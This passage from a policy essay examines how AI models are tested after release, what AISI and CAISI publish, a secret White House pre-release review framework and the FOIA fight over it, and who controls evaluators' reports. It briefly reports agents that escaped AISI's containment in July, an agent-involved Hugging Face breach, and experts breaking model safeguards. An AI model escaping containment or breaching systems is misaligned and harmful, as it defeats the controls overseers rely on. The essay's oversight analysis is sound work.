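A finding made after a model's release can also improve the tests for later models. The July incident led to the simulated challenges that AISI ran on GPT-6 Astra before its release. Testing a released closed model also gives defenders some warning of what open models will soon be able to do.

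Earlier testing would not have removed the need to test Fable 5 again. It had thousands of hours of testing before launch, yet the government acted on Amazon's finding just three days afterward. But acting on the same finding is usually less disruptive before release. The government's review delayed GPT-5.6's wider launch by 13 days, which inconvenienced people waiting to use it, whereas withdrawing Fable 5 interrupted work people had already begun with it. The option of testing after release therefore does not justify rushing the tests before it.

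### What AISI publishes and withholds

A tester normally tells the developer about a flaw first, so that the developer can fix it before attackers learn of it. Security officials may also need to know early. Once the developer has fixed the flaw, there is less reason to keep the result secret, although publishing details of the attack may still expose other companies' models to it.

AISI publishes a good deal, including named results for both checkpoints of Mythos Preview, with the number of attempts, and an account of its own failure to contain the agents in July. But it keeps many test questions private, and its 2025 trends report did not name the models whose safeguards its experts had broken.

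Publishing the names of the tested models could help a criminal pick the one with the weakest safeguards. But leaving them out prevents buyers from choosing the strongest and puts less pressure on the company with weaker safeguards to improve them. AISI could name the models after developers have had time to fix them. Because AISI depends on companies for access, it also has some reason to avoid embarrassing them, and outsiders can't easily judge how much this affects what it publishes.

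### The halt in American reports

In June 2026, the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed the news on 10 June, two days before the order on Fable 5. CAISI tested that model's safeguards later that month, and the public learned its opinion from Anthropic, the model's developer.

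CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out after the halt began, so the halt was not complete. The restriction may have applied mainly to American models, since all three of these are Chinese open-weight models. Officials may also have relaxed it. Either way, the US government's tests are little help to an American company choosing between two American models.

Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News in November. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company has some reason to want a respected tester if it expects to do well in tests, or if it wants to deal with a single federal body instead of many states.

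### The secret framework

At about the same time, the White House finished the framework that Trump's June order had called for, which sets out voluntary reviews of models before release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on 4 August that officials would show the details only to participating companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling".

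The framework concerns models before release, but its secrecy also affects testing afterwards. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI's access could depend on an American document that the British public can't read.

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people ask for federal records. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. It sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, presents the group's argument that secrecy would let officials favour some companies and punish others without anyone being able to check.

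The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) reports that almost all of the text was blacked out. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

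The government did have to provide a list describing the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises it:

| Withheld records | Pages | Main reasons the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and confidential government advice |
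| A draft of the order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Confidential government and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about approved partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the cybersecurity law, and confidential customer lists |

The dates show that the government was approving partners at least five weeks before it finished the framework. The earliest message is from the day before OpenAI gave about 20 approved companies access to GPT-5.6, though the list doesn't name the model.

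The government warned in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is plausible for the list of partners, because knowing which companies had early access to a model with strong hacking skills would help someone who wanted to steal that access. Officials also have good reason to hide the tasks in a hacking test, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass it.

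It is harder to see why the whole framework has to be secret. Companies that aren't taking part can't prepare for a review if they don't know its rules, and outside experts can't point out mistakes. The government says it can't separate any part that would be safe to release, but rules about deadlines, appeals or who makes a decision should reveal little to an attacker. A judge could read the seven pages in private and test the government's claim. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November.

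### The centre and the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff at the US centre to report informally to one of its offices. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

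Both effects are possible, and the second could be valuable to a centre with such a small budget. But the centre is in a weak position to resist pressure. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been running the centre. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

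If the centre had to publish its methods and results within a fixed time, with dangerous details removed, officials would find it harder to suppress an unwelcome result. When only the White House and the developer see a finding, outsiders can't tell whether anyone changed it.

### What outside reviewers may publish

Private evaluators have a similar problem with the companies they examine. In a dispute in autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to Reuters, while an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum called for evaluators to have the final say.

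Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret, since a detailed report could reveal how they train their models or give attackers a working jailbreak. But a company can also use confidentiality to hide a bad result, so it matters a lot whether the company may remove only sensitive facts or may also change the conclusions.

METR's report on the Hugging Face breach shows why even the power to redact matters. METR kept its own conclusions, but OpenAI made cuts to the excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so readers had to take more of the analysis on trust. METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage future invitations, and no rule about redactions would have removed that worry.

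In one compromise, the company would propose cuts and someone independent of both sides would decide on them. The published report would mark each cut and give a general reason for it. A government agency with security-cleared staff could make these decisions, provided it didn't also depend on the company's goodwill.

### Separating testers from the people who set standards

Sometimes the same official writes a standard and decides whether a model meets it, as the NSA's director does under Trump's June order. An official in that position may be reluctant to admit that the standard was badly chosen. With private evaluators, the more common worry is that the company being tested chooses and pays them.

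The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new federal body that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. Auditors would then have less reason to please developers in the hope of being hired again. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system. The federation prefers private auditors partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

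The proposal would separate the people who run the tests from the body that sets the requirements for testers. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body, so a president might influence which auditors it accredits or where it sends them. Companies could also choose not to take part. The federation is mainly for testing before release, so the scheme would need a rule for when an updated model requires a new audit.

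Publishing test results may matter more than separating testing from standard-setting. The US road safety agency both crash-tests cars and sets national safety standards. It publishes its test data, so carmakers and independent engineers can challenge its results. An AI testing agency could work the same way, but for now outsiders often can't see the results.
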